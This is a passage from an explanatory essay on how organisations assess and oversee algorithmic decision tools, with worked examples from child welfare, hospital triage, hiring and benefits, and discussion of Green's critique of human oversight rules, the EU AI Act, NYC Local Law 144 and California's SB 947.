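| Cost of errors | Expected performance, and how serious an error would be |
| Data quality | The quality of the data, and how much poor data the task can tolerate |
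| Model unobservables | The importance of facts missing from the data, and their effect on performance |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors, and how many they can tolerate |
| Error detection and mitigation | How easy errors are to notice, and how much work it takes to put them right |

The team marks its idea on each grid. Red squares signal a high risk, and the position of the mark suggests what to change.

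Saxena and colleagues apply this framework to two tools from Allegheny County that use county records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which families to investigate, so a false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a miss can leave a child in danger. Hello Baby uses its prediction to offer support to parents of newborns, who are free to decline. A false alarm there means an unnecessary offer, and families the model misses can still use services open to everyone. The screening tool therefore needs excellent performance, which is unlikely with sparse and inconsistent records, while Hello Baby can be useful with moderate performance. Two models with the same AUC could fall in different squares because the county uses their predictions differently.

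It is useful to notice this before spending money on a model. But Saxena and colleagues applied the matrices to cases whose histories they already knew, and nobody has tested whether teams that use them cause less harm. Terms such as "moderate" and "excellent" aren't defined numerically, so a hopeful team could place its own idea in a safe square. The published comparison also doesn't apply the error-detection matrix to the screening tool, although screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Applying it might have made the tool look safer, at least for children whose risk it underestimated.

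### Who decides what counts as an impact

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written forecast of whom a system could affect, how it could harm them and what the organisation will do about it. Canada's federal government, for example, has agencies fill in a questionnaire that places an automated system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Impact assessments may produce a score, a public report or a list of promised safeguards.

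The people who write an assessment also decide what to put in it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued that assessors construct impacts as measurable stand-ins for the harms people experience. If a stand-in is poor, an organisation can control the measured impact while the harm continues.

Suppose the benefits agency defines the impact of its fraud tool as the share of stopped payments that families win back on appeal. It stops 1,000 payments, 200 of them wrongly. Only 20 of the wronged families appeal, and 15 win. The measured impact is 1.5%, although 20% of the decisions were wrong. A longer appeal form would lower the figure further. The families could have pointed this out, but the agency did not consult them when it chose the measure.

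It would help to involve affected people earlier and to give an outside body the power to reject the assessment. Without such a body, the agency explains itself but no forum can question it, which falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it. The assessment may still be worth having, because an agency that has recorded a risk and ignored it will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have known. This happened to Robodebt's officials when the Royal Commission read their legal advice.

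### A hospital triage score, step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that Dobbe and Wolters draw on. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for systems where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts name a loss and work back to the decisions that could lead to it.

For example, a hospital might use software to score each patient who arrives at the emergency department, and a nurse might use that score to set the order of treatment. The loss is a patient's death or lasting injury because treatment came too late. The hazard, meaning the situation that could lead to this loss, is a seriously ill patient waiting with a low priority.

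The analysts next draw who controls what, and what each party learns in return.

| Who or what | Controls | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Staffing, and the rules for using the score | Waiting times and incident reports |
| Vendor | How the software calculates the score and treats missing values | Faults that the hospital reports |
| Software | The number on the nurse's screen | The patient's electronic record |
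| Triage nurse | The patient's priority | The number, the patient and the record |

A weakness already visible in the drawing is that the nurse never learns what happened to the patients she moved down the queue, and the vendor hears about a fault only if someone at the hospital recognises it.

The analysts then take each action in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four prompts for this, and for the nurse's power to lower a patient's priority they might produce the following:

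- She lowers it when she shouldn't, because the software calculated a low score from missing data.
- She fails to lower it when she should, and a sicker patient waits behind someone who is stable.
- She lowers it too early, before the blood pressure reading arrives.
- She leaves it low for too long, after the patient has got worse.

Suppose the software adds 3 points for low blood pressure, 3 for high blood lactate (a sign that the body may be short of oxygen) and 2 for fast breathing. It recommends urgent treatment at 5 points or more. One patient has all three problems and should score 8, but the software hasn't received his blood pressure or lactate result, so it treats both as normal and gives him 2. The nurse had marked him urgent because he looked ill, but she lowers his priority when she sees the score.

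Both the software and the nurse followed their instructions, and the score would have passed an accuracy test on complete records. The analysts now ask why the nurse's action made sense to her. Perhaps the screen showed only the score, the department was full, and managers had told nurses to justify any departure from the score.

The basic requirement is that nobody may lower a patient's priority using a score that lacks an essential reading. The analysts turn this into duties for each party. When readings are missing, the software must show which ones and withhold the score. Managers must give the nurse time to take the readings, and must not count her refusal to lower a patient's priority as a departure from the score. The word "Verify" on the screen did not reliably reduce errors in Skitka's flight experiment, so a warning beside the score, though easier to add, may not be enough.

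If lactate results take an hour, the requirement will leave most patients without a score when they arrive, and the hospital may need a simpler score that uses only what a nurse can measure immediately. The hospital also needs to test the new design with nurses, using deliberately incomplete cases, for instance through joint activity testing.

System safety also gives the hospital something to monitor before anyone is harmed. Rismani and colleagues define an attribute as an observable property and a criterion as the limit for that property. Here the attribute is the share of downgrades that rest on incomplete scores, and the criterion is zero. If the share rises above zero, the department is in a hazardous state, even if no patient has been harmed yet.

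How well STPA works depends on who takes part, since a team without a triage nurse may not know that blood pressure readings arrive late. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Engineers tend to judge the method by how many hazards it uncovers, which are easier to count than prevented accidents. The evidence is weaker still for machine learning. Dobbe and Wolters wrote guidelines based on system safety for organisations that use machine learning models, but did not test the guidelines in practice.

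### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many laws rely on a human overseer to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that recommend or require human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

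Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions does not apply where a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision, and an agency can satisfy it by adding someone to click "approve". Discretion does not help if people use it badly. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. They suggest that overseers should be free to disagree, understand the system and avoid relying on it too much, but Green finds little evidence that the first two improve decisions or that people can manage the third.

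Green also objects that the promise of oversight helps justify the use of bad tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

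Oversight can also shift blame from the people who adopt a system to those who operate it, as the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to adopt the system were more responsible.

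He proposes that agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. He would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
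| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must then test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if decisions improved and staff could oversee it as expected, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. It would also publish its justification and submit it to the public or an elected body for approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses a similar procedure for surveillance technology, and its city council can refuse a department's request after a public meeting.

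#### Objections to the proposal

Testing how well overseers catch errors is difficult. Suppose the benefits agency plants 30 wrong flags among ordinary files and its caseworkers catch 24, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the true rate could be mediocre or excellent. With 300 planted flags and 240 caught, the interval would be about 75% to 84%, but a small agency may not have the staff or time for a test that size. People may also be more careful during a test than after years on the job. Judges in the field changed fewer decisions in response to advice than participants did in some laboratory studies, so experiments with the public could mislead in either direction.

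The evidence against human overseers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions the Allegheny screeners as an exception, and later work adds others, such as the physicians who kept most of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them. A partial safeguard may be worth having if it requires few resources and nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

Green's procedure also requires an agency to justify only the new tool, not a crude written rule it already uses or its caseworkers' hunches. Green replies in part that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to leave things as they are. But while his procedure would make a bad algorithm harder to adopt, an agency could still keep a bad rule without justifying it.

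Public approval also does not guarantee that a tool is harmless. The Dutch parliament passed the benefits law that ruined families, and Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the sentencing tool that judges ignored. A majority may be content with a tool that harms a small group. Green calls public participation in such decisions an open challenge, and his proposal to ban some uses outright is a partial answer. He also concedes that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. He did not try out the procedure, and when he wrote, none of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test how people and algorithms work together before putting the algorithms into use.

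### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act relies on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, benefits, policing and courts. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

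Article 27 also requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's impact before first using it. With some exceptions, the duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, the risks to those people, the arrangements for oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. They don't have to show that the oversight works, so an agency could describe its caseworker's role in detail without testing whether she catches errors.

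None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Any effect on harm therefore can't be measured for years.

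#### A duty to make people aware

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they find the wording weak. A vendor might think that a paragraph in the manual is enough, but the pilots in the fire-warning trial acted on a false message even though they knew better.

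The duty also falls on the vendor, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. A vendor can change the screen and the instructions, but it can't give a caseworker fewer files or more time. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. They also argue that courts should give weight to the word "effectively" by asking whether the measures worked.

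Proving a breach would be difficult. A caseworker who accepts one wrong flag may have deferred to the tool or misread the file. Showing a bias toward deferring normally requires evidence from many decisions, and re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention, such as 200 flagged files approved at 15 seconds each. In hiring, people may not even agree on the right answer. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the common 80% benchmark, yet the overseer may still judge the selection fair.

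A vendor worried about this duty might also design a system that makes people distrust good advice. This would protect the vendor, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it decides about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could, for instance, require separate rates of reliance on right and wrong advice, which would reveal both over-reliance and undue distrust.

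### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates automated hiring and promotion tools rather than the people who oversee them. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, and the audit doesn't cover what recruiters do with the tool's results.

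Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. The high pass rate is hard to interpret because an employer with a bad result has every reason not to publish it. The low posting rate is also ambiguous, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company can decide that its recruiters have the final word and that it therefore needs no audit, and an outsider can't distinguish this from ignoring the law. The law therefore gives employers a reason to say that a human is involved, but doesn't require them to show what that human does.

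Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

California has taken the opposite approach and made rules about the human reviewer. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. In an example from National Law Review's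 *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reports a worker for chronic absence, but the employer can't act on the report if the reviewer finds from the file that the worker was on protected leave.

The employer must also give the worker a written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must name someone to contact, and the worker can ask for a description of her data. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law.

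SB 947 is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. He objected that the earlier bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with innocuous tools, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 947 does not protect job applicants whom software rejects. Newsom also signed a separate health care law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

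Requiring a reviewer to corroborate the output is stricter than requiring a signature, because the reviewer has to look at evidence and can block the decision. But SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", so an employer may argue that the software was only one of several factors and that no duty arose. The reviewer may also check the output against the same data that produced it. If a faulty clock recorded a warehouse worker as absent on ten days, a manager who compares the software's report with the clock's records will not find the error. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and until then there will be no record of how often reviewers check other evidence.
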